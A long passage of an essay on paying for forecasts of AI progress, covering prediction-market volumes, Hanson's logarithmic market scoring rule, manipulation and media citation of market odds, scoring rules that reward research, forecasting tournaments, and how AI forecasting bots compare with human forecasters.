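American regulators became much more permissive in 2025, and monthly trading on prediction markets rose from millions of dollars to billions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Whitaker and Mazlish had wrongly expected no dramatic expansion even if governments removed every legal obstacle.

Most of this money has little to do with planning for the future. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Polymarket also had a $686,000 market on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in one week.

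The political writer Richard Hanania, who changed his mind about prediction markets after reading the essay, argues that a mistake in the essay supports its larger point. Whitaker and Mazlish assumed that questions outside sport would be too slow and obscure for gamblers. The platforms turned out to have plenty of questions that settle quickly, and many people enjoy betting on them. But people still bet little on questions whose answers would be informative.

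The gamblers have attracted informed traders, as the essay's theory predicts. Hanania cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found the top 0.1% of Polymarket traders make 67% of the profits. He thinks the winners are largely bots and some insiders. One of his readers objected that people can trade frequently without a bot, and that many of the biggest winners rely on their own judgment. For someone who wants forecasts of AI, which markets the profits come from matters more than who earns them. A skilled forecaster can research the 100-hour question, football or tomorrow's Bitcoin price, and football and Bitcoin offer far more losing bets to profit from.

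My Awesome Newsletter's *Response to "Why prediction markets aren’t popular"* (2024) gives weather derivatives as a counterexample. These contracts pay out according to measurements such as rainfall or temperature. They attract neither savers nor gamblers, and every gain is someone else's loss, yet people trade them. The newsletter makes the same argument about contracts on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing. Those contracts took five or six years to attract much trading.

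The newsletter describes both markets as sharps trading against sharps, but this seems wrong for the weather market. An energy company that sells less gas in a mild winter has a good reason to buy a weather contract even at a poor price. Weather derivatives therefore look like hedging, which Whitaker and Mazlish allowed for. The newsletter also gives no figures for the market's size.

Its example of crop insurance is more useful to someone who wants new markets to exist. The US Department of Agriculture created both the policies that pay farmers when rainfall is low and the rainfall index used to settle them. Contracts on AI's effects might need similar help to get started. A chain of bookkeeping firms could in principle buy contracts that pay if bookkeeping employment falls, but *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* acknowledges that firms have so far shown too little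 demand for this kind of protection.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

A sponsor can pay for traders' profits if gamblers won't. In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson described an automated trader, now usually called the logarithmic market scoring rule, that always offers to trade and can lose only a limited amount, which the sponsor covers.

The sponsor first chooses a number b, in dollars, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. If the automated trader has sold Y yes contracts and N no contracts, its cost function is

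C(Y, N) = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Anyone who trades pays the amount by which the trade increases C. The price of a very small purchase of yes contracts is

price = e^(Y/b) ÷ (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Y and N both start at zero, so the opening price is 50 cents. Suppose b is $10,000 and our trader's research has raised her estimate of the 100-hour question to 70%:

- She buys 8,473 yes contracts for $5,108, which moves the price to 70 cents.
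- If the answer is yes, she receives $8,473 and makes $3,365.
- If the answer is no, she loses the $5,108.
- Her expected profit is (0.7 × $3,365) − (0.3 × $5,108) ≈ $823.

She stops at 70 cents because any further contracts would cost more than she thinks they are worth. If the research had lowered her estimate to 30%, she would instead have bought contracts that pay out if the event doesn't happen, and expected the same profit.

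The rule also scores forecasts. Each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the previous one (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026, *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*). In Hanson's version, a forecast's score is b times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This is a proper scoring rule, so someone who trades once expects to do best by moving the price to the probability she believes is right.

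The scores of all forecasts except the opening and final ones cancel out, so the sponsor's total payment is the final score minus the opening score. The final score cannot be higher than zero, because ln 1 = 0, and the opening score is b × ln 0.5. The sponsor therefore loses at most b × ln 2, or $6,931 when b is $10,000. This limit rises with the number of possible outcomes. With eight outcomes that start out equally likely, it is b × ln 8, three times as much.

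An expected profit of $823 won't cover $5,000 of research. Profits grow in proportion to b, so the sponsor would have to set b at about $60,800 and could lose about $42,100. The trader would have to stake about $31,000, and by her own estimate she would have a 30% chance of losing it all. Unless she can spread her risk over many such bets, she will probably want a larger subsidy. For the $50,000 research project that would help 100 examination boards, b would have to be ten times as large, and the sponsor would risk about $421,000 for research that a $50,000 grant could pay for directly.

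Most of the sponsor's money may also go to people who did no research. As the deadline approaches, the answer becomes obvious and the price moves to nearly zero or nearly $1. With b at $10,000, the traders who move it there from 70 or 30 cents collect about $6,100 on average, compared with $823 for the researcher. Some of them may only have read METR's web page a minute before everyone else, a kind of race that Hirshleifer considered wasteful. The sponsor could avoid much of this cost by ending trading in April. That would suit the examination boards, who need an answer months ahead, but the market would not provide a forecast in May.

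A subsidy that is slightly too small may achieve nothing. In this example, the trader does none of the research if b is $50,000 and all of it if b is $61,000. Galanis and Mikhalishchev found a similar jump in a more general model where traders can buy information before each trade. For most contracts, a slight fall in the cost of information can guarantee that the price reaches the truth, while the average answer in a poll improves only gradually as the cost falls. Their traders are perfectly rational and have infinitely many chances to trade, so the exact threshold in a real market would be hard to predict.

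Hanson's rule suits small markets because a trader never has to wait for someone else to take the other side of a bet. Ford, Google, General Electric and Chevron have used such markets internally.

### Which AI questions people trade

The main AI question on Polymarket in late 2026 is which company will have the best model at the end of a given month or year. Polymarket settles it using Text Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) says the year-end question uses the ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December, without the optional adjustment for answer style. In late September, Anthropic had a 75% chance of finishing the year first.

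The monthly prices can change quickly. Humphries reported an 8% chance on 27 September that Google would have the best model at the end of October. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that by 13 October the chance was 70%, with Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%. The change mattered to Google's rivals, but it would not help a graduate choose a career. A company can take first place because voters like its answers slightly more, and the ranking doesn't measure how much the models have improved overall.

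Trading volume is a poor measure of how much research a prediction market pays for. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*, a copy of Polymarket's data, shows $29.0 million of trading on the January 2026 version of this question. About a quarter of that, $7.5 million, was on whether the winner would be Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, which did not win. Some of these traders were probably betting against Meituan for a small but nearly certain return.

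More detailed questions attract much less money. Traders exchanged $233,000 on which company would have the third-best model at the end of February, according to Accrue's *Which company has the third best AI model end of February*. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* is a set of questions about how high the scores will go, which comes closer to measuring ability. By June 2026 it had attracted $95,000, including $38 in the previous day. These questions settle as no if the leaderboard closes permanently, so a low price could partly reflect doubts that it will stay open.

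Kalshi runs a market on which company's model will have the highest coding average on LiveBench, a test whose problems are regularly rewritten so that models can't memorise the answers. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in August that traders were offering almost 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if Anthropic wins. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic a median chance of 35%, slightly less than it gave OpenAI. If the panel was right, traders could have expected to make about 25 cents on each Anthropic contract they sold. The panel may have been wrong, or the market may have been too small for anyone to bother correcting.

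The Kalshi question also leaves out some possible winners. It lists nine companies, and if any other company comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. Abacus.AI, which had the fifth-best model in August, wasn't listed. The panel gave a 9.5% chance to an unlisted winner, so by its estimate the nine prices should have added up to about 90 cents rather than $1. There were no offers to buy contracts on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu.

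The gap between buying and selling prices, called the spread, can also make research unprofitable. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had attracted $319,365 of trading by early November 2026. The most likely range was $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion, quoted at 65.5%. A yes contract on that range cost 68.3 cents and a no contract cost 37.3 cents. Together they cost 105.6 cents and always paid $1, so the spread was 5.6 cents. A trader whose research raised their estimate from 65.5% to 68% couldn't have expected to profit from trading on it.

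The nearest equivalent of the 100-hour question is Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, which uses play money. It covers many thresholds, so readers can see a range of possible outcomes. In February 2026 its traders gave a 53% chance that the best horizon would exceed 20 hours by the end of the year and a 5% chance that it would exceed 50. Public models had reached 27 hours by November, so the traders' median was slightly too low.

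### The proposal to sponsor AI markets

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, published in June 2026, proposes that AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropic donors pay for more useful markets. Traders would forecast what AI will be able to do, as well as employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. If traders expected AI to improve rapidly but employment to barely change, readers could infer that they expected businesses to adopt AI slowly.

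Sponsors could stake their own money on both sides of a question, as under Hanson's rule, or pay other people to post offers to buy and sell, which Polymarket already allows. People who post these offers will sometimes lose money to better-informed traders. The sponsor's payments make up for those losses, and so indirectly pay for the traders' research. But someone who knows nothing about AI can collect the payments by posting offers close to the current price. If no informed traders turn up, the sponsor's money narrows the gap between buying and selling prices without funding any research.

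The essay gives four tests of a good contract:

- Verifiability: anyone can check the outcome.
- Stability: someone will keep publishing the data and measuring it in the same way until the contract settles.
- Robustness to gaming: the quantity is too large for a trader to change it in order to win a bet.
- Attention: enough people care about the question to trade on it.

Contracts on official American employment figures do well on the first three. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for about 830 occupations every year, and no trader can hire or fire enough people to change the total for a major occupation. But contracts on unemployment have so far attracted little interest. According to the essay, this is because a market without traders has wide spreads and noisy prices, which discourage anyone from becoming the first trader, and a subsidy could break this cycle.

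The 100-hour question has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. People who follow AI pay close attention to METR's estimates. But the result depends on METR, a single non-profit, continuing to publish a measurement it has already had to redesign. An AI company could also change the answer by delaying a release from June to July. If its employees could bet on the question, they might profit from the delay.

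The essay acknowledges that nobody knows how much sponsorship would be enough, but Hanson's rule gives a rough estimate. Covering 830 occupations at one, two and five years would take 2,490 yes-or-no contracts. If each has to repay $5,000 of research, the sponsors could lose about $105 million. Paying researchers $5,000 per question directly would cost about $12.5 million. Both figures are probably too high, because research on one occupation would help with others. Large AI companies could afford either, but the comparison supports Whitaker and Mazlish's argument that subsidised markets are an expensive way to buy information. A hired team can also explain its reasoning and say how the forecast would change under different policies, which a market price doesn't show. Markets have the advantage when the sponsor doesn't know whom to hire, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade.

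Manifold found that subsidies did little to increase trading unless they made a question one of the best opportunities on the site. Paying to show a question to more users worked much better. Real money may attract professionals who would ignore play money, but they too will compare a subsidised AI question with everything else they could trade. Sponsors might therefore do better with large subsidies for a few questions than with small ones for thousands.

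A reader of the essay raised a different problem, that a few large sponsors with similar opinions could produce a market with plenty of money and a narrow spread but no new information. Under Hanson's rule this shouldn't happen just because the sponsors agree, since their opinions don't affect how the automated trader sets prices and anyone can move the price by trading. The concern is stronger if the sponsors trade themselves, or if the traders all rely on the same few sources. Many traders would probably start from METR's trend and the AI Futures Project's model, which already depend on each other. AI companies would also have an interest in which questions they sponsor, and might be more willing to pay for a market on how soon their models will pass a difficult test than for one on how many people will lose their jobs.

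### Moving the price on purpose

Someone may want a forecast to look higher or lower than it should. In a market with a b of $10,000, moving the 100-hour price from 50 to 70 cents costs $5,108. If the true chance is 50%, the contracts bought are worth $4,236, so the manipulator expects to lose $872. Anyone who notices can expect to make the same $872 by moving the price back. Manipulators can therefore help pay for research, just as gamblers do. But this works only if an informed trader is watching, and few people will monitor a small market all year for a chance at $872.

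*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market to see how long such distortions last. Most of the simulated traders had between $100 and $1,000 and received noisy information about the state of the race. A much richer trader with a mistaken view then joined and temporarily moved the price, in proportion to their share of the money in the market. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when the other traders copied the market price or were slow to change their minds.

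The simulated traders received new information about the race in every round, which helped them correct the price. People trading on what AI will do in 2032 would get much weaker evidence for years, so a distorted price could last longer.

Smart and colleagues also point out that much of the evidence for the accuracy of prediction markets comes from sites that strictly limited how much each person could stake. PredictIt's limit was $3,500 per market in 2025. But in 2024, Kalshi announced that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million, and a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, which temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, so the trader may have been well informed, but outsiders can't tell from the price alone whether a trader is confident or trying to manipulate the market.

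Manipulating a forecast is more worthwhile if journalists repeat it. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, has an agreement to use Polymarket's data, and CNN, CNBC and Fox have similar deals with its rivals. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with news articles that quoted the odds. Journalists quoted a market about 33% more often after its odds moved by at least five percentage points with heavy trading in one direction. The same news may have caused both the trading and the coverage.

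A market can be large enough to pay for modest research and still be cheap to manipulate. In the market that repays $5,000 of research, moving the price from 50 to 55 cents takes about $6,400. A sponsor might aim for about this depth, and existing technology markets are close to it. In the markets where Ibrahim and Zaki could measure the effect of trading, a five-point movement typically went with $21,773 of net buying or selling, but in technology markets the figure was only $8,144.

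But journalists rarely quote the markets that are cheapest to move. About 1.4% of the movements led to a quotation within a week. Among the least prominent fifth of markets, a five-point movement cost about $5,200, and journalists quoted 0.55% of them. Among the most prominent fifth, it cost about $57,000, and they quoted 6.93%. The expected cost of each quoted movement, which is the cost of a movement divided by the chance of a quotation, was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million regardless of prominence. In technology markets, large movements did not reliably lead to more quotations, perhaps because reporters already cover product announcements directly.

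A manipulator might pay far less than $0.7 million. The calculation treats all the money as spent, but the manipulator would own contracts and could sell them later. It also uses the average chance of being quoted, but a manipulator would choose a question likely to excite journalists.

On 10 October 2026, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. repeated a Polymarket post giving a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month (*Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). It told investors that the probability was far too high to ignore, because the traders had real money at risk, but did not mention how much money or what would count as a pause. There is no evidence that anyone manipulated this price, but readers could not judge how easily someone could have. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that journalists quoting a market price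 also report the platform, the exact wording of the contract, the time and the recent trading volume, much as they would give the sample size and dates of an opinion poll.

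## Paying people and AI systems by the accuracy of their forecasts

A sponsor can also pay forecasters directly for accuracy, without a market. With the Brier score, the sponsor picks an amount M and pays M × (1 − Brier score), so a perfect forecast earns M and a completely wrong one earns nothing. The Brier score is proper, which means forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

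However, a forecaster can be honest without doing any work. Suppose M is $10,000 for the 100-hour question. Someone who has done no research and says 50% gets $7,500 whatever happens. If research would move her belief to either 70% or 30% with equal probability, her expected Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0.21 and her expected pay would rise to $7,900. Few people would spend weeks on a question to earn another $400.

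The research raises her expected pay by 0.04M, so M must be $125,000 to cover $5,000 of work. Most of that money wouldn't reward the research, because she would get $93,750 just for saying 50%, compared with an average of $98,750 if she did the research.

### Rules that reward research

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule that gives a forecaster the strongest reason to do research when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. For a yes-or-no question on which everyone starts at 50%, the forecaster says whether the event is more or less likely than that, and she gets the maximum if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. If research raises her chance of being right from 50% to 70%, it is worth 20% of the maximum to her. A maximum of $25,000 is therefore enough to pay for $5,000 of work, while the Brier rule needs a maximum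 five times as large.

The payments for the two answers differ when the starting probability isn't 50%. If everyone starts at 20%, the sponsor pays the full amount for correctly saying "more likely" and a quarter of it for correctly saying "less likely". A forecaster who still thinks the probability is 20% expects the same payment from either answer, so she gains nothing by guessing.

Even this rule costs the sponsor $17,500 on average for $5,000 of work, because the forecaster could have made $12,500 on average by guessing. The sponsor could avoid the extra cost if the forecaster risked her own money. The forecaster would receive $12,500 for a right answer and pay $12,500 for a wrong one, so her average gain would be $5,000. But many good forecasters can't afford to lose $12,500, or wouldn't want to risk it.

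The bet also reveals only which side of 50% a forecast is on, since a forecaster who says 51% earns the same as one who says 99%. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a rule like the Brier score makes honest reporting strictly better than misreporting, but a small reward gives forecasters little reason to be careful. If the Brier rule makes up a fifth of the mixture, the maximum payment has to rise to about $29,800, and a forecaster who believes 70% and reports 90% loses only $238 on average.

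The sponsor also has to know what the forecaster believed before doing any research. Suppose public information supports 60%, but the sponsor sets the bet at 50%. Research that would move her to 70% or 50% is worth nothing to her, because she can say "more likely" either way. The Brier rule would still reward it, though only by 0.01M. Li and colleagues proved that if the best possible rule makes research worth a share c of the maximum payment, the Brier rule always makes it worth at least c². The 100-hour example meets this minimum exactly, because 0.2² is 0.04. They also proved that no rule chosen without knowing the starting belief can guarantee more than 32 times as much as the Brier rule does. Although that limit is loose, it makes the Brier rule a reasonable choice for a sponsor who knows little about the forecasters.

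A sponsor with many questions would normally add up the scores, but this can also waste money. Suppose ten questions all start at 50%, and research has a one in ten chance of revealing the answer to each. If the sponsor averages ten separate bets, the research raises the forecaster's expected payment by 5% of the maximum. If she can choose one question to bet on after doing the research, the increase is about 33% of the maximum, because she has a 65% chance of knowing at least one answer. Li and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind for grading students who review one another's work. It is better suited to a teacher who wants students to read carefully than to a sponsor who needs all ten forecasts, because the forecaster has no financial reason to take care over the other nine.

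### How much research a score can buy

Forecasters usually do research in small steps rather than buying it all at once for $5,000. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) includes joint work with George Noarov and Matthew Weinberg on a forecaster who keeps buying small pieces of evidence and decides when to stop. In their model, the forecaster has to predict tomorrow's toss of a coin that may be biased, and can pay a fixed fee for each toss today. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg derived an index of how precise a forecast each scoring rule will produce, and used it to find the best rules.

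Under the Brier rule, the reward for more evidence shrinks quickly. Suppose M is $10,000, each toss costs $10, and every possible bias is equally likely at the start. The first toss raises the forecaster's expected pay by $278, the eleventh by $10.68 and the twelfth by $9.16, so she stops after about eleven. Her estimate of the coin's bias will typically be off by 11 percentage points. Halving that error takes about 50 tosses, and she won't buy that many unless M is about $160,000, sixteen times as much.

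The best rule depends on how people learn and on what the sponsor can afford. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) limited the average payment instead of each individual payment. They found that the logarithmic rule, which Hanson used for his automated trader, does best for coins like this one, and that the Brier rule does best in a more general setting where a forecaster collects large amounts of data.

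The sponsor must also decide when to ask for forecasts, since someone researching the 100-hour question might learn something in January and something else in April. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) found that paying for one final report is enough if the evidence the forecaster is looking for would settle the question, or if any discovery could only move her forecast in one direction. Otherwise, the sponsor may get more work from her by letting her report as she goes. Rewards that rise over time backfire, because she can slack off early and lie about what she has found.

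### Cautious forecasters

The calculations so far assume that forecasters care only about their average pay. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who can earn up to $100 under a Brier-type rule and believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an average of $81.25. A report of 50% earns $75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%.

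The large payments needed to reward research make this worse. Under the $125,000 rule, a forecaster who honestly reports 70% gets either $113,750 or $63,750, when she could have had $93,750 for certain. Suppose she would only just accept a coin toss that wins her $57,000 or costs her $28,000. She is fairly bold, since most people would refuse that gamble, but under Liu and Saona's model of caution she would still report about 60% instead of 70%.

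The simple bet avoids this problem when it starts at 50%, because both answers then offer the same two payments. Even a very cautious person picks the side she thinks is more likely. To get an exact probability from cautious people, a sponsor can pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A more accurate forecast earns more tickets, and even people who dislike risk want the best chance of winning.

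Caution also affects whether people do the research at all, though a little caution can make them more willing to do it. In Liu and Saona's example, research moves the forecaster's probability from 50% to either 75% or 25%, and she earns the maximum for naming the right side. If that maximum is $25,000, someone indifferent to risk would pay up to $6,250 for the research. A moderately cautious person would pay up to about $6,600, because the research makes her earnings more certain. An extremely cautious person would pay almost nothing, because she might still be wrong after doing the research.

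### Prizes for coming first

Contests usually pay for rank, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 100 people enter a contest with ten unrelated questions, and all believe each event has a 60% chance of happening. The entrant with the best total Brier score wins $10,000. If everyone reports 60%, they tie and get $100 each.

Now one of them reports 70% on every question. Her expected score worsens slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25 per question. But she beats everyone else if at least seven of the ten events happen, which has a 38% chance, so her expected winnings rise from $100 to about $3,800. If the others copy her, they all tie again, and someone can gain by moving to 80% or back to 60%, so the reports soon stop showing what anyone believes.

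Real entrants disagree with one another, so exaggerating gains them less than this. But Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want both to score well and to beat their rivals should report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Rank prizes therefore push reports away from 50% while caution pushes them towards it, and a reader can't correct for either without knowing which is stronger.

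Metaculus has usually divided its prize pools in proportion to the square of each entrant's total score, which spreads the money more widely than a single prize for first place. Squaring still favours risk, because an even chance of 0 or 20 points counts as 200 on average, while a certain 10 points counts as 100.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a contest that removes the reason to exaggerate. They hold a lottery for each question. Everyone starts with the same chance of winning, and an entrant's chance then rises or falls depending on how her score compares with the average of the others' scores. Suppose there are five entrants, and four of them report 50%. The fifth has done some research and believes 70%:

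- If she reports 70%, she has a 23.2% chance of winning if the event happens and 15.2% if it doesn't, which averages 20.8%.
- If she reports 100%, she has a 25% chance if the event happens and 5% if it doesn't, which averages 19%.
- If she does no research and reports 50%, she has a 20% chance.

The forecaster does best by reporting what she believes, but her research has raised her chance of winning by only 0.8 percentage points, so the prize would have to be $625,000 to make $5,000 of work worthwhile. When there are more questions, each question has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most, which makes the best forecaster more likely to come first. Rafael Frongillo and colleagues later showed that the number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of entrants, so a contest with hundreds of entrants may need thousands of questions. The guarantee that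 honest forecasts are the best strategy also assumes that the questions are unrelated, but most questions about AI progress are related.

### Tournaments about AI

In late 2020 Metaculus launched a tournament called Forecasting AI Progress, with $50,000 in prizes. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt put up $30,000 in prizes for forecasts on six questions on Hypermind, a French forecasting platform. The prizes attracted skilled forecasters, but those on Hypermind expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, to be about 13% by June 2022, and it was 50%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

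The *Labor Automation Tournament*, which Metaculus launched in 2026, has 93 questions on employment, wages, education and the use of AI, with answers due by the end of 2030 or 2035. It supplies the forecasts for a public website, the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub. When Metaculus announced the site, the US government was projecting that employment would grow by about 3% over the next decade, while the forecasters expected it to fall by about as much.

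This is useful information for planners, but the prizes can't have paid for much research. The $30,000 set aside for accuracy comes to about $320 per question. In early December, Metaculus (2026) reported a median of 27 active human forecasters per question, which leaves about $12 per forecast. Even that overstates the financial incentive, because most entrants will win nothing and the winners will wait years to be paid. People must be taking part mainly for other reasons, such as interest in the subject or reputation.

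Metaculus therefore also pays its Pro Forecasters, whom it recruits from about the top 0.2% of its community, to forecast the same questions and explain their reasoning. It uses past accuracy to choose the forecasters and a fee to pay for their work, whereas a scoring rule tries to do both at once. A professional could still do less work than promised, but the written explanation makes this easier to spot, and she could lose future assignments if her record is poor. The $5,000 set aside for comments similarly pays contest entrants to explain their forecasts, which they otherwise have little reason to do because it helps their rivals.

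Other contests include some questions about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) offered $10,000 in prizes for forecasts on politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Only the forecasts standing on 17 January counted towards the prizes. This rule keeps the contest manageable for people with jobs, but it gives entrants no financial reason to update their forecasts after that date.

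The largest regular prizes now go to people who build AI forecasting systems, or bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers about $175,000 a year, mostly through a $50,000 contest held every four months. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot-makers competed for $30,000 on 348 questions. By spring 2026, 173 bots, 111 of them built by people outside Metaculus, were forecasting on 297 scored questions. The prize money came to about $1.50 per question for each outside bot. Someone who has already built a bot can enter for little more than the cost of running it, so $1.50 is a much stronger incentive for a bot-maker than $12 is for a human forecaster.

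### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting has improved quickly. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 did no significantly better than always saying 50%. By July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models scored better than the human crowd but clearly worse than experts.

FutureEval compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten Pro Forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pro Forecasters led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

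The teams may still differ in skill despite the statistical tie, because a comparison of this size can miss a fairly large difference. The professionals' lead of 8.9 points in late 2024 wasn't statistically significant either. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. But professionals had taken nine of the top ten in the spring, and the bots have closed most of a large gap in about a year.

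The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone, although bots can't win its prizes. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third. In July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places by 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the standings were public. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September. No AI had won before, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

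Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Preseen's bot had fallen to around fortieth place by July. Rankings can also mislead because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It would also have come 33rd among just the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

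The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on a changing set of questions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the best AI systems had probably caught up. But the superforecasters had last answered questions for the test in 2024, so the two groups were not forecasting the same events. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

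Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and the test supplies the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 forecasters on the test and found that 442 did worse than that price. None, including the superforecasters' median, clearly did better after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. A high score on these questions therefore shows that a system can use a good forecast it is given. It is weaker evidence of how well the system would do on a question that has no market.

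The strongest claims for AI forecasters come from people selling them. The founder of one company told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already made most of the easy profits and other people's bots had started competing for the rest. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who also work for a company with an interest in the field, describe an experiment in which six leading AI models traded real money for 57 days and all lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. The successful companies may have much better systems, but founders whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

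If the $2 million figure is right, that founder made more in seven months than FutureEval pays all its winners in eleven years. People with the best forecasting systems therefore have a strong reason to trade with them and keep them private.

### The price of one forecast

AI has changed the cost of forecasting more than its accuracy. Astral Codex Ten asked a system from FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. FutureSearch's forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while hiring a team of superforecasters to research a question for several weeks would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

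Forecasts for the 2,490 questions about employment in 830 occupations would cost about $20,000 at $8 each, compared with about $105 million for subsidised markets. An $8 forecast might be much worse than one based on $5,000 of careful work, and nobody will know how good the answer about colds was until 2040. But most of the 830 occupations would never get $5,000 of research, so the realistic alternative is often no forecast.

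Cheap AI forecasts also remove much of the need to pay by accuracy. A scoring rule is useful when a sponsor can't see whether a person has done the work. With an AI system, the sponsor can pay for more searches and more attempts, and check a log of what it read. An AI system also doesn't need a bonus to compensate it for risk. The sponsor still needs scores to decide which system to buy, and the company that built it has its own incentives. For example, a company competing for first place in a well-known contest could tune its bot to exaggerate its forecasts, as a human contestant would.

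### Whether the accuracy carries over to AI

These contests cover many subjects, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee good forecasts of AI progress. The spring 2026 FutureEval included questions on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March. Forecasters can start from years of quarterly figures to predict Tesla's deliveries. The 100-hour question has a much shorter record, and its answer depends on when a few companies release their models and whether METR can still measure them.

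An AI system's general forecasting skill may not carry over to forecasts of AI progress, since human superforecasters' skill doesn't seem to have carried over reliably. They earned the title by forecasting mostly political and economic events, and those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated how well AI would do on several tests. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI experts, including many people worried about AI safety, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

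Astral Codex Ten also asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems forecast well, and admitted that rejecting the first answer he disliked was "a bad look". He may be right about the systems' limits, and their agreement is only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because they probably read many of the same sources and may use similar underlying models.

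AI systems may also have more difficulty with questions about AI than with questions about other subjects, such as an election in Nepal. A model's training ends months before anyone uses it, so what it learned about the best AI systems may already be out of date. It can search for newer results, but it first has to detect that it needs them.

The direct way to find out would be to score people and AI systems on a large set of questions about AI progress alone. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score advantage of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved questions. A season of FutureEval has roughly 300 on all subjects. A set about AI alone would need even more questions than they calculated, because the answers tend to be correlated.

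### What still needs paying for

Someone still has to choose the questions. A planner may want to know what AI will do to bookkeeping, but an AI system can't be scored on that until somebody turns it into questions about wages, vacancies or software sales. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving said it wanted to fund this work, along with tools that write large numbers of questions for training and testing AI forecasters. It also wanted questions that would inform decisions, such as what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax.

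AI can help write and resolve forecasting questions. Metaculus runs a $1,000 contest called MiniBench every two weeks, in which software does both. This is a cheap way to compare bots. But software that selects questions for quick and clear resolution may produce hundreds that no planner would ask, a problem prediction markets also have.

New data is more expensive. AI systems can't get a time horizon from METR's web page that METR hasn't measured, no matter how many of them read it. Better reasoning may move the 100-hour forecast a little, perhaps from 50% to 55%, but the uncertainty left after that is mostly about unreleased models and company plans. A sponsor with $50,000 might improve the forecast more by paying for another round of measurements than by buying 6,250 more forecasts at $8 each.

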